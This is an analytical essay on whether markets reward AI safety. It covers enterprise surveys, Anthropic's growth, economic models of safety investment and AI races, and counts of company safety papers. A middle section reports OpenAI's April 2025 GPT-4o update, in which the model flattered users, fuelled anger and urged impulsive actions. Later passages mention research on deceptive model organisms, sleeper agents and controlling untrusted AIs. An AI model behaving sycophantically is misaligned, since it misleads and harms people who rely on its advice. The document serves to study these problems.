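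*The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), by the polling company Morning Consult, is the largest and most recent of these surveys. It surveyed 3,003 American managers and executives in July of that year, including 500 at companies with at least 5,000 employees and another 500 at companies with 1,000 to 4,999. Those whose companies had changed their AI tools in the past year gave the major reasons for the change.

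| Survey | Quality or performance | Security | Price or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, 2024 | 42% | 46% | 44% |
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | 61% | 22% | 36% |
| Morning Consult, July 2026, 5,000 employees or more | 49% | 48% | 22% |
| Morning Consult, July 2026, 1,000 to 4,999 employees | 65% | 65% | 28% |

The surveys differ too much to show a trend, so the sharp fall in the figures for security in 2025 and the later recovery may not be real. Menlo's category was "security and safety" in 2024 and security and compliance in 2025, while Morning Consult asked about security, privacy and data governance. Menlo's 2025 figures may also come from very few people. Only 11% of its 150 respondents, or 16 or 17 people, had changed supplier in the past year. If only those people were asked for their reasons, the 22% who named security were about four people.

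Morning Consult's result deserves the most weight. Morning Consult also asked which factors were very important in deciding whether to keep or change a platform. At the largest companies, 78% of respondents chose accuracy, 75% chose security, privacy and data handling, and 73% chose legal and compliance requirements. Total cost ranked eighth of twelve factors, at 52%. A manager can call a factor very important without ever acting on it, so the reasons for actual changes are better evidence. They show the same order.

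These buyers want protection mostly for their own companies. Legal compliance is a partial exception, because a company that is legally liable for harm to outsiders has a reason to look for a model that avoids causing it.

Security can also mean little more than buying from a familiar supplier. Morning Consult found that 73% of the largest companies had approved or were using Microsoft's Copilot, against 20% for Claude. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 senior executives at very large companies, conducted for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. In it, 65% preferred established suppliers where possible, citing trust, easier integration and simpler purchasing. A cautious company may well decide that its data is safest with the firm that already stores its email. That choice rewards Microsoft for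 its contracts and data controls, whether or not it does alignment research.

The same investor's May 2025 survey, *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues), found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy as reasons for choosing a model. One executive explained that all the models now did most tasks well enough. This suggests that buyers give more weight to security once rival products perform alike, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that AI companies will compete on safety as carmakers do. However, buyers also give more weight to price, and extra safety work costs money.

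### What the money buys

Companies sometimes give up a product they wanted because it doesn't meet their security requirements, which is stronger evidence that they value security than a ranking is. Subscription Insider's *Survey* reports on a poll by Madrona, a venture capital firm, about AI trials that never reached everyday use. 55% of respondents named trouble connecting the tool to their other systems as a top reason, and 52% named security, privacy or compliance requirements. Only 27% said that the tool had not worked as promised. A developer that meets customers' security requirements therefore wins sales that a more capable but less secure rival would lose.

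The concern is strongest with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as changing records or sending messages. Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* names cybersecurity and data worries as the main obstacles to using more of them. Still, many companies seem willing to buy agents before working out how to supervise them. Deloitte found that 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, while only 21% had a mature system for governing them. Some of the others may have one by the time they deploy.

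Businesses can also buy protection separately from the model. Among the start-ups described by VentureBeat, HiddenLayer and Lasso Security look for suspicious activity aimed at language models, while Private AI and Kobalt Labs find and remove sensitive information from the data that models use. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, reports that incidents of possible data loss involving generative AI more than doubled. An employee could cause one by pasting a confidential contract into a public chatbot. The company sells products to prevent such incidents, so its figures are also advertising, but they show which risk it expects customers to pay to reduce.

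### Why Anthropic's growth does not settle the matter

Anthropic is the company best known for safety, and its rapid growth is the strongest apparent evidence that customers pay for safety, though growth alone does not show that safety is why they buy. Kahn reported in December 2025 that Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $10 billion, more than ten times what it had earned in 2024. It had also overtaken OpenAI in revenue from APIs, the interfaces businesses use to build models into their own products, with $3.1 billion against $2.9 billion.

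But Anthropic was also best known for models that write code. In Menlo Ventures' 2025 survey, Claude had 42% of the market for code generation, twice OpenAI's share, and Menlo dated Anthropic's rise to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. In an earlier report, quoted by Willison, Menlo said that some businesses switched when that model became the best available. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues attribute much of Anthropic's gain in customers' spending to coding, and say that its progress in writing, reasoning and analysis also impressed buyers. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic and Wang's firm has one in OpenAI, but they agree that coding was important.

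Individual customers told Kahn much the same. Figma, the design software company, used OpenAI's models for many of its early AI features but chose Claude for a product that builds working apps from written instructions, because Claude wrote better code. Microsoft had relied on OpenAI's models for its office software and turned to Claude because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, also made Claude easy to buy through its cloud service. By July 2026, price was also part of the discussion. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, calculated that Claude Opus 4.8 was the best value, although expensive per word, because it finished a typical business task to a given standard for about $2.56.

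The speed at which customers upgrade supports the same conclusion. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had moved to Claude 4 Sonnet, and the share using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen from 83% to 16%. A month of ordinary use can hardly reveal a model's rare failures, so these customers must have trusted Anthropic's own testing or cared more about the improvement than the risk. Trust in Anthropic may be a result of its safety work, so safety may have contributed to the fast upgrades.

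Separating the two explanations would require comparing two models that code equally well and cost the same but differ in how often they leak data or obey malicious instructions, and the market seldom offers such a pair. Anthropic's executives partly avoid the problem by counting reliability as safety, which makes working code a safety feature and both explanations true. But under that definition, "customers pay for safety" means little more than that customers pay for products that work, which is no reason to expect them to pay for protection against a pandemic.

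### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Dario Amodei thinks that selling to consumers creates worse incentives than selling to businesses. He told Kahn that consumer companies tend to sell their users' attention to advertisers, which rewards them for making products addictive. This view is convenient for Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses and whose chief rival, OpenAI, had 800 million weekly users. But OpenAI had shown that spring how a company could harm its users by giving them what they seemed to like, even without advertising.

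On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI said this behaviour raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional dependence.

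The cause lay in the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI combined several reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

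An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. With weights of 0.9 on the main signal and 0.1 on the ratings, the honest answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4. The model now learns to flatter, even though the developer never decided to reward flattery and the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal.

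OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and the automated tests generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, the small group of users who received the update seemed to like it.

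The doubts came from OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before its release. Some said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about a change in tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but no test before release measured either. The company gave more weight to encouraging numbers from users than to a few testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

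By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model's behavior was a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), on Tuesday. It said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million.

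OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let some users try new versions early, and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for stopping a release even if the A/B tests looked good. It also said people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. A user who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband is neither malicious nor dissatisfied, so tests for misuse and tests of satisfaction can both miss the harm to her.

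### Do people prefer to be flattered?

The A/B test is some evidence that users like flattery. OpenAI runs such tests on real users and combines thumbs-up ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. But the update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Users may have liked those improvements and tolerated the flattery, or not noticed it in the short time they had. A cleaner experiment would give people the same advice with and without flattery, then check weeks later how their decisions had turned out. OpenAI claims only that users' feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

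Even a small bias is enough to cause trouble, because training repeats it many times. The padding in the first ChatGPT's answers arose this way. People gave high ratings to answers that pleased them as they read, and the model learned to produce more like them.

The market arguably worked in this case, since OpenAI withdrew an update to a popular product within days without a regulator ordering it to, but this version was bad enough for the problem to become obvious over a weekend. A slightly less flattering version might have raised the ratings, passed the same tests and stayed in use.

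### Who has a reason to pay

Buyers pay most readily to prevent harm that they suffer and notice. The bank can count its refunds, and its clients will complain if the assistant insults them. Daniela Amodei is largely right about these harms, and competition should keep reducing them with little help from people concerned about catastrophe.

A buyer may also be harmed without noticing in time. The person who resigns in a temper after a flattering chat bears the loss, but she enjoyed the conversation and may never blame the chatbot. Similarly, the bank may miss a leak that is too rare to show up in a trial. Both might pay for a safer model if they could recognise one, so independent tests that showed which models are safer could create new demand.

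Better information does much less to make customers pay for safety when the harm falls on somebody else. The bank doesn't want its own assistant to explain how to make a bioweapon, which is presumably why safeguards against such answers reassure Anthropic's customers, along with safeguards against leaked secrets and hate speech. But the bank is paying to protect its own reputation, and it gains almost nothing if the developer also refuses the same question from an anonymous subscriber, who is more likely to act on the answer than a bank customer asking about mortgage rates. Some customers even have a reason to pay for less protection. A user who wants sexual pictures of a classmate would prefer an image model without the filter, even if he fully understood the harm to her.

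Daniela Amodei described a harder case. Anthropic had held back its powerful Mythos class of models because of the risk of cyber warfare, and wanted to give people more time to repair the weaknesses the models could exploit. Customers agreed that defence mattered, she said, but they still wanted the model. She described this as a tension over timing, but it is also a conflict over who benefits. A customer with early access gets the whole advantage, while the delay protects everyone with vulnerable software, including people who have never bought anything from Anthropic.

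## How much safety will competing firms supply?

Firms decide how much safety to produce while competing with one another, so customers' wishes don't fully determine how much they get. Economists had long had a standard account of this for ordinary products, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, applied it to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019).

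Suppose a carmaker knows how often its brakes fail, and its customers know too, from tests or from other drivers' accidents. If the brakes fail often, customers who care will buy another car or insist on a lower price. The carmaker's reputation will suffer, and it may face lawsuits and stricter rules. A company that expects to stay in business for many years therefore loses money by selling dangerous cars, even if its managers care only about profit. With perfect information and a well-functioning market, it should spend as much on safety as society wants.

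This conclusion does not cover harm to outsiders. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a fault that could lengthen the cars' stopping distance and so endanger pedestrians as well as the people inside.

AI also differs from cars in other ways. The developer may not know how dangerous its product is, since nobody can fully explain a neural network's decisions or test every possible input. An overconfident developer will spend too little on safety even if it would have to pay for every accident. Some harms are also larger than any company could pay for, and future generations cannot sue or take their business elsewhere. Finally, the standard account assumes that customers and courts give companies feedback. If one system suddenly moved years ahead of the rest, which Askell and colleagues treat as a hypothesis, its owner could gain a huge advantage before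 customers or courts had time to react.

They also assume for most of the argument, without believing it, that companies care only about profit. Most other motives would make companies more careful, so the assumption gives something close to a worst case. They warn that treating companies as if they care only about profit can make them behave that way.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes similar market failures and explains why the law may not correct them. Victims can already sue AI companies, but they may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, especially when the developer has not fully disclosed how it manages risk. The developer, the application builder, the deployer and the user may also share responsibility. Agents that act with less human supervision make it even less clear who is liable. When liability is unclear, companies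 have less reason to prevent harm to outsiders.

### How far one firm falls short

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer that spends x million dollars on safety leaves an expected harm of 100/x million. Spending 1 million leaves 100 million of harm, and spending 10 million leaves 10 million. Society as a whole pays for both the precautions and the remaining harm, so it wants to minimise

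x + 100/x.

Suppose that spending x on safety leaves harm of 100/x. The sum of spending and harm is lowest at x = 10, where one more dollar of spending would prevent one dollar of harm. A firm that bears only a share a of the harm minimises x + 100a/x instead, so it chooses x = 10√a.

| Share of the harm that the firm bears | Spending on safety | Remaining harm | Total cost to society | Harm to others |
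|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| A quarter | 5 | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| 4% | 2 | 50 | 52 | 48 |

*(All amounts are in millions of dollars.)*

A firm that bears a quarter of the harm still spends half of the ideal amount on precautions, and its shortfall costs society only 5 million. The loss grows quickly as the firm's share of the harm gets smaller. The firm that bears 4% pays a total of 4 million for precautions and its part of the harm. If it spent the ideal 10 million on precautions, it would pay 10.4 million in total. By spending less, it saves 6.4 million but costs society an extra 32 million.

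The same company could have both shares, since it may bear much more of the loss when its model leaks a bank's files than when a stranger uses the model to attack a hospital. A company worth 1 billion dollars that causes 25 billion in damage can't pay for more than 4% of it, whatever a court orders. Such a company could spend a lot on preventing leaks and still neglect the larger danger of attacks. The exact figures depend on the invented formula, but a firm will spend too little under any formula in which precautions cost money and others bear part of the harm those precautions would prevent.

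### A method that five firms need

Making a firm pay for the harm it causes still gives it too little reason to fund research that its rivals can use for free. A consortium could share the cost, but firms may drop out. Suppose a new safety method costs 12 million dollars to develop and would save each of five firms 4 million. The firms would gain by funding it together, but no firm would gain by funding it alone.

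If all five share the cost equally, each pays 2.4 million and gains 1.6 million. If one firm stays out and uses the method once the others publish it, the remaining four pay 3 million each and still gain 1 million each, while the firm that stayed out gains the full 4 million. Every firm would therefore prefer to stay out while the others pay. But if two firms stay out, the other three pay 4 million each and gain nothing, so they have no reason to fund the project.

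The five could solve this by keeping the method from anyone who doesn't pay, which would turn it into a club good. That would protect the budget, but a sixth developer that couldn't afford the fee would carry on without it, and its model might cause an accident.

A failure to cooperate can benefit the public. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which is good for customers. When firms fail to share the cost of safety, however, outsiders lose along with the firms. Firms can agree on a level of safety while competing to build better models.

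### A developer and its deployers

Usually more than one company can make a model safer, since the developer trains it and each deployer can train it further. Tsoy analyses how they divide the work. In the paper's example, several travel agencies use the same language model to answer customers, and the model may give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The companies act in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety data to collect for training the model.
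2. Each agency bargains separately with the developer over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The agencies compete for customers by deciding how much to sell.

At each step, the companies anticipate what will happen in later steps. The agencies bear the losses from accidents, through damaged reputations or penalties. The developer bears none of these losses directly, but a safer model is worth more to an agency, so the developer can charge more for it.

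Accidents become rarer as the companies collect more data, although each addition helps less than the one before. For each unit an agency sells, the part of its costs that more safety data could remove is

b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here n is the developer's data and k is the agency's own. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general data is less useful to a travel agency than data from its own customers. The number b sets how expensive accidents are, and β sets how quickly data reduces them. If a unit of data costs the agency λ, and A is the profit it loses when its cost per sale rises by one, then it will collect

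k = max(0, K − n^ρ), where K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

This means that each agency has a target, K, and makes up any shortfall the developer leaves. If β = 1, λ = 1 and bA = 100, the target is 10, because the agency faces the same trade-off between spending and harm as society did in the first example. Each agency adds 3 if the developer's data is worth 7 to it, and 6 if the data is worth only 4. Customers are equally safe in both cases, and the developer's choice affects their safety only if the data is worth more than 10 to each agency.

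The developer's shortfall is related to who pays, because the developer has already paid for its data when bargaining starts, and the fee only divides the gain from using the model. In the same example, suppose there are 20 agencies, the developer gets 40% of the gain in each deal through a fixed subscription, and ρ is one half. The developer will then collect 16 units of data, worth 4 to each agency. One more unit would cost the developer 1 and save the agencies 2.5 in total, but the developer's 40% of that saving would only just cover the cost, so it stops at 16.

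The 20 agencies then collect 6 units each, or 120 in all, which brings the total to 136. The developer could have produced the same safety for everyone with 100 units, because all the agencies can use its data, so the industry wastes 36 units. The agencies pay for most of the rest. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the developer to do more, but each bargains only over its own fee.

Competition among deployers has the opposite effect. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take bookings from its rivals. Those bookings are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole, so deployers tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. With five deployers whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, the formulas give a target about one and a half times the most profitable level for the industry. However,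 adding more deployers leaves each with fewer sales and less to gain from lowering its costs, so more competition doesn't always mean more safety.

These results support the view that markets can supply a good deal of safety against everyday errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the companies consider only the accident costs that reach them. Deployers can also invest more in safety than the amount that maximises what Tsoy calls market welfare. This does not show that customers get too much safety, because market welfare in the main text means profits plus customers' benefit from what they buy, and leaves out the harm that accidents do to those customers.

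Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix and finds that doing so does not always raise the ideal investment. A safer model lowers the agencies' costs, so they sell more, and each additional sale carries some risk that more data cannot remove. Both versions omit people who buy nothing, except where their injuries lead to a fine or a scandal.

The appendix also shows that moving part of the existing liability from the deployers to the developer doesn't change safety investment, because the developer charges higher fees to compensate. Adding new liability usually increases investment, but it can reduce investment when companies can do little to prevent the accidents, because the extra cost shrinks the business that pays for safety.

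### How a weak rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a legal minimum for safety can make products less safe. In the paper's simplest model, the developer first raises a product's safety to some level, and one deployer then raises it further. Each pays the square of the amount it adds. The product's revenue equals its final level of safety, and the two companies share that revenue.

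Suppose the developer and deployer share revenue equally. Without any rule, the developer raises safety to 0.25, the deployer raises it to 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875. If a regulator requires the deployer to reach at least 0.49, which is less than the two already achieve, the developer can stop investing, because the deployer must supply the whole 0.49 or leave the market. The deployer complies, so safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, the deployer's profit falls to about 0.005, and the developer's rises to 0.245.

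The developer couldn't have done this without the rule, because a deployer that started from zero would have stopped at 0.25 and the developer would have lost revenue. The drop in this example is tiny, but Laufer and colleagues prove that in their simple model, some rule of this kind backfires whenever both companies get part of the revenue. They also simulated three deployers in a market where companies chose performance as well as safety. A rule for deployers alone lowered safety in two of the three products.

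Tsoy finds no such effect. In Tsoy's model, deployers already make up the difference between the developer's work and their own target, so a rule that requires less than that target changes nothing. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, a deployer adds the same amount however little the developer has done, unless a rule forces it to fill the gap. Tsoy's model is the more realistic one if deployers notice and correct a poorly prepared AI model. Deloitte found that most companies lacked a mature system for governing agents, which suggests that many would fail to do so.

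A rule for both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer 1, each makes a profit of 0.25 instead of 0.1875, and the product is twice as safe. They could not rely on a private promise to do the same, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the deployer would earn more by stopping at 0.75, leaving the developer worse off than if it had never agreed. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation. But the companies gain here because safety brings in revenue, so the example doesn't show that they would welcome rules about harms their customers don't care about.

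### The race to be first

Each of these models has a single developer. Tsoy considers several developers in an appendix and finds that they would charge lower fees but invest about as much in safety. That analysis leaves out the pressure to release an AI model before a rival does. According to Bengio and colleagues, a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors, and countries that want to lead in AI may face a similar choice.

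*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme form of this pressure, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and only the winner's precautions matter. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

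A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that skill matters much more than skimping on safety.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. The lower safety matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, so it costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

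s = µ / (en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams both choose full safety. Five teams choose only 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60%. More rivals make each team less careful because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own lack of precautions.

Each of the five competitors expects a value of 0.08 from the race, but would expect 0.2 if they all chose full safety. The model doesn't count harm to anyone outside the race, so this loss is in addition to the usual problem of firms ignoring the harm they do to others.

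Now suppose every team knows every capability. The leader can afford to be careful only if it is well ahead. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of the next team can choose a safety level of 0.3, because the other team would have to give up all its precautions just to draw level. If the lead is only 0.05, the leader can afford almost no safety. There is also a case in between, where each team knows only its own capability. For µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

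| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is always safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a result they call counter-intuitive. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. More information generally makes the race more dangerous, but when both enmity and the importance of skill are low, the race can be safer if everyone's capability is public than if each team knows only its own.

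Adding teams can reduce the danger if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues mainly suggest encouraging teams to merge and making them less hostile to one another. When teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 reduces the danger for five teams from 60% to 20%. Nobody can measure µ or e for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts.

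### Why the race may be less dangerous

Askell and colleagues accept that competition could drive safety down in this way, but they question several of the model's assumptions. The first developer to reach the market may not have much of an advantage, because later entrants can learn from its research and know more about what customers and regulators want. Some economists think these benefits often outweigh those of being first. Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in API revenue, which also suggests that an early lead in AI doesn't necessarily last. But when customers leave quickly, a developer has more to fear from falling behind as well as less to gain from being first.

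The race may also have no finish, with companies competing indefinitely to stay ahead, as they do in many industries. They would still have a reason to hurry, especially when the leaders are close together, but a company with a large lead could be more careful with less risk of losing its place. Repeated competition also makes cooperation easier, because a company that breaks an agreement this year has to deal with the same rivals next year.

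Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't usually compete by abandoning safety. The most plausible explanation, according to Askell and colleagues, is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make failures expensive enough to keep companies from cutting safety below a tolerable level. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no customers, courts or regulators, and the only penalty for carelessness is the disaster itself. It therefore fits risks such as leaked bank records poorly and is more relevant to catastrophic risks, where a company may never have to pay for most of the harm.

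The result about information needs the most revision. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that the case of complete ignorance was close to reality, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build such an AI or which approach would work. Developers today publish benchmark scores and release models that rivals can test, so they can hardly return to ignorance. They can realistically choose only how secret to keep their capabilities, and in the example with five teams, that choice changes the chance of disaster by less than one percentage point.

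Secrecy also makes trust, and therefore agreement, harder to build. The model omits this effect, though Armstrong and colleagues mention it in a footnote. All five teams would be better off if they all chose full safety, but each would then be tempted to cut its precautions slightly and win, so they would need some way to check one another's work. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well these work in the long term.

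## Which safety problems do companies study, and which do they neglect?

If competing firms can't keep the benefits of a discovery to themselves, they should prefer research on problems that their own customers will pay to solve. Published papers offer a rough check of this prediction. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They counted only technical work on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or to help people do large-scale harm. This excludes studies of chatbots that repeat stereotypes and work on repairing systems already in use.

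A paper counted if a company linked to it on its website or if the first author worked there. Each paper went into one category.

| Topic | What the researchers try to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
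| Robustness | Keep behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce a system's attempts to gain power | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Detect and reduce deception | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Find kinds of AI that are safer from the start than today's | 2 | 3% |
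| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Build models that misbehave on purpose, in order to study them | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting with one another | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do | 0 | 0% |

The four largest topics account for 69 of the 80 papers. A topic may be small because it is new or because researchers doubt that it will work, so these counts alone don't show that companies choose topics for profit. Delaney and colleagues therefore asked what a company would gain from studying each topic.

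### What a company gains from a topic

They considered three incentives. Safety research can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its models more useful. They left out the convictions of founders and staff because it is hard to tell which topics these would favour, although such convictions may lead a company to do more safety work than its interests require.

Human feedback helps companies in all three ways. It makes chatbots less likely to insult people, which protects the company's reputation, and less likely to produce hate speech or criminal advice, which the law may forbid. Its largest benefit is that it makes chatbots more useful, as the commercial history of RLHF shows. But the category also includes ideas that are years away from a product. In one of them, iterated distillation and amplification, a person works with many copies of a trusted AI,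 a stronger AI learns to imitate the whole team, and the process starts again with the stronger AI. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to prefer methods that bring benefits sooner. So although this is the largest category, its hardest problem, supervising systems that people can't fully check, may still get too little research.

Companies have little commercial incentive to study model organisms, which are AI models deliberately built to have a flaw such as deception. The name comes from biology, where researchers study mice when experiments on humans would be too difficult or risky. A company that announces it has built a deceptive model may alarm the public. Clear evidence of deception could also bring new regulation, and a company is more likely to lose a negligence case if there is proof that it knew how its product might fail. The research also does little to improve the product,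 since these models are simpler than the ones the company sells.

The argument about reputation is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic used its sleeper-agent experiments, which belong to this category, in sales material for businesses, apparently to reassure buyers.

Interpretability research is harder to explain by commercial incentives. Customers barely notice it and its commercial benefits are indirect, although it impresses the technical staff that companies want to hire. Anthropic wrote about two-thirds of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may be the reason, which would mean that market incentives don't account for a substantial part of the published work.

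Incentives of this kind can also explain opposite outcomes. Delaney and colleagues mention that companies might avoid studying interpretability because progress could hasten burdensome rules about explaining AI decisions, or might study it because progress could put them ahead of rivals once the rules arrive. An account that fits either outcome is hard to test against existing papers, so Delaney and colleagues' predictions about later research are more informative.

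### How the 2024 forecast has fared

Delaney and colleagues expected three small topics to stay unattractive to companies over the next few years: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They expected somewhat more work on honesty, power-seeking, unlearning and controlling untrusted AIs, and saw little reason for the four largest topics to shrink much.

Strauss and colleagues provide a partial check. They also counted papers from Meta and Microsoft, and their data run to March 2025, eight months beyond the earlier count. They describe research on agent safety, which includes interactions between AI systems, as "notably absent" from company work despite the boom in agents. This agrees with the forecast for multi-agent safety, though most of the papers they counted predate it.

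Their categories can't be used to test the other two predictions. They group work on deception under alignment, where new work on model organisms would be hard to pick out among many other papers, and they have no category for safety by design.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 tests of how agents behave, so agents are no longer a neglected subject. But a test of one agent reveals little about how several interact, and the count covers the whole field, so it doesn't measure companies' share of the work. The forecast about multi-agent safety therefore has some support up to early 2025. Testing the other two forecasts still requires a count of papers from 2025 and 2026 that uses the original categories.

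Each prediction could fail. Companies increasingly sell agents that act on their own, and customers will want those agents to deal safely with other companies' agents. But when those dealings go wrong, nobody may know whom to blame, which would give each developer less reason to prevent the failure. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs interacted in ways that were hard to predict, and the American stock market briefly lost roughly a trillion dollars.

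For model organisms, the uncertainty is mostly about Anthropic. Its researchers pioneered the approach, and Delaney and colleagues thought they might continue even against the usual incentives. Safety by design has a more basic difficulty, since it would mean moving away from deep learning, the method behind all the leading models, without a well-researched replacement. The British government has put £59 million into one version of safety by design.

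### What happens after release

Delaney and colleagues left out most harms caused by products already in use. Strauss and colleagues started from those harms and defined safety much more broadly, to include reliability, bias and privacy. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025, and classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research.

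Many papers have authors at several institutions, so most of the comparisons divide the credit among those institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI is credited with half the paper. By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities produced 3,578. Safety and reliability made up about 16% of the company papers and 12% of the university papers.

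Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing, most of which takes place before a model is released, while work on bias came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in the collection, although cloud companies charge deployers for filters by the message. Outsiders therefore have little published evidence of how well filters, one of the most widely sold forms of safety, work in practice.

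They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas where deployed systems could do serious harm. The search found 67 company papers, or 4% of all company papers on generative AI, and 217 university papers, or 6% of the university total. Many of them were not safety research, which accounted for only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the financial ones.

| Area | Company papers | Share of all company papers | University papers | Share of all university papers |
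|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
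| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

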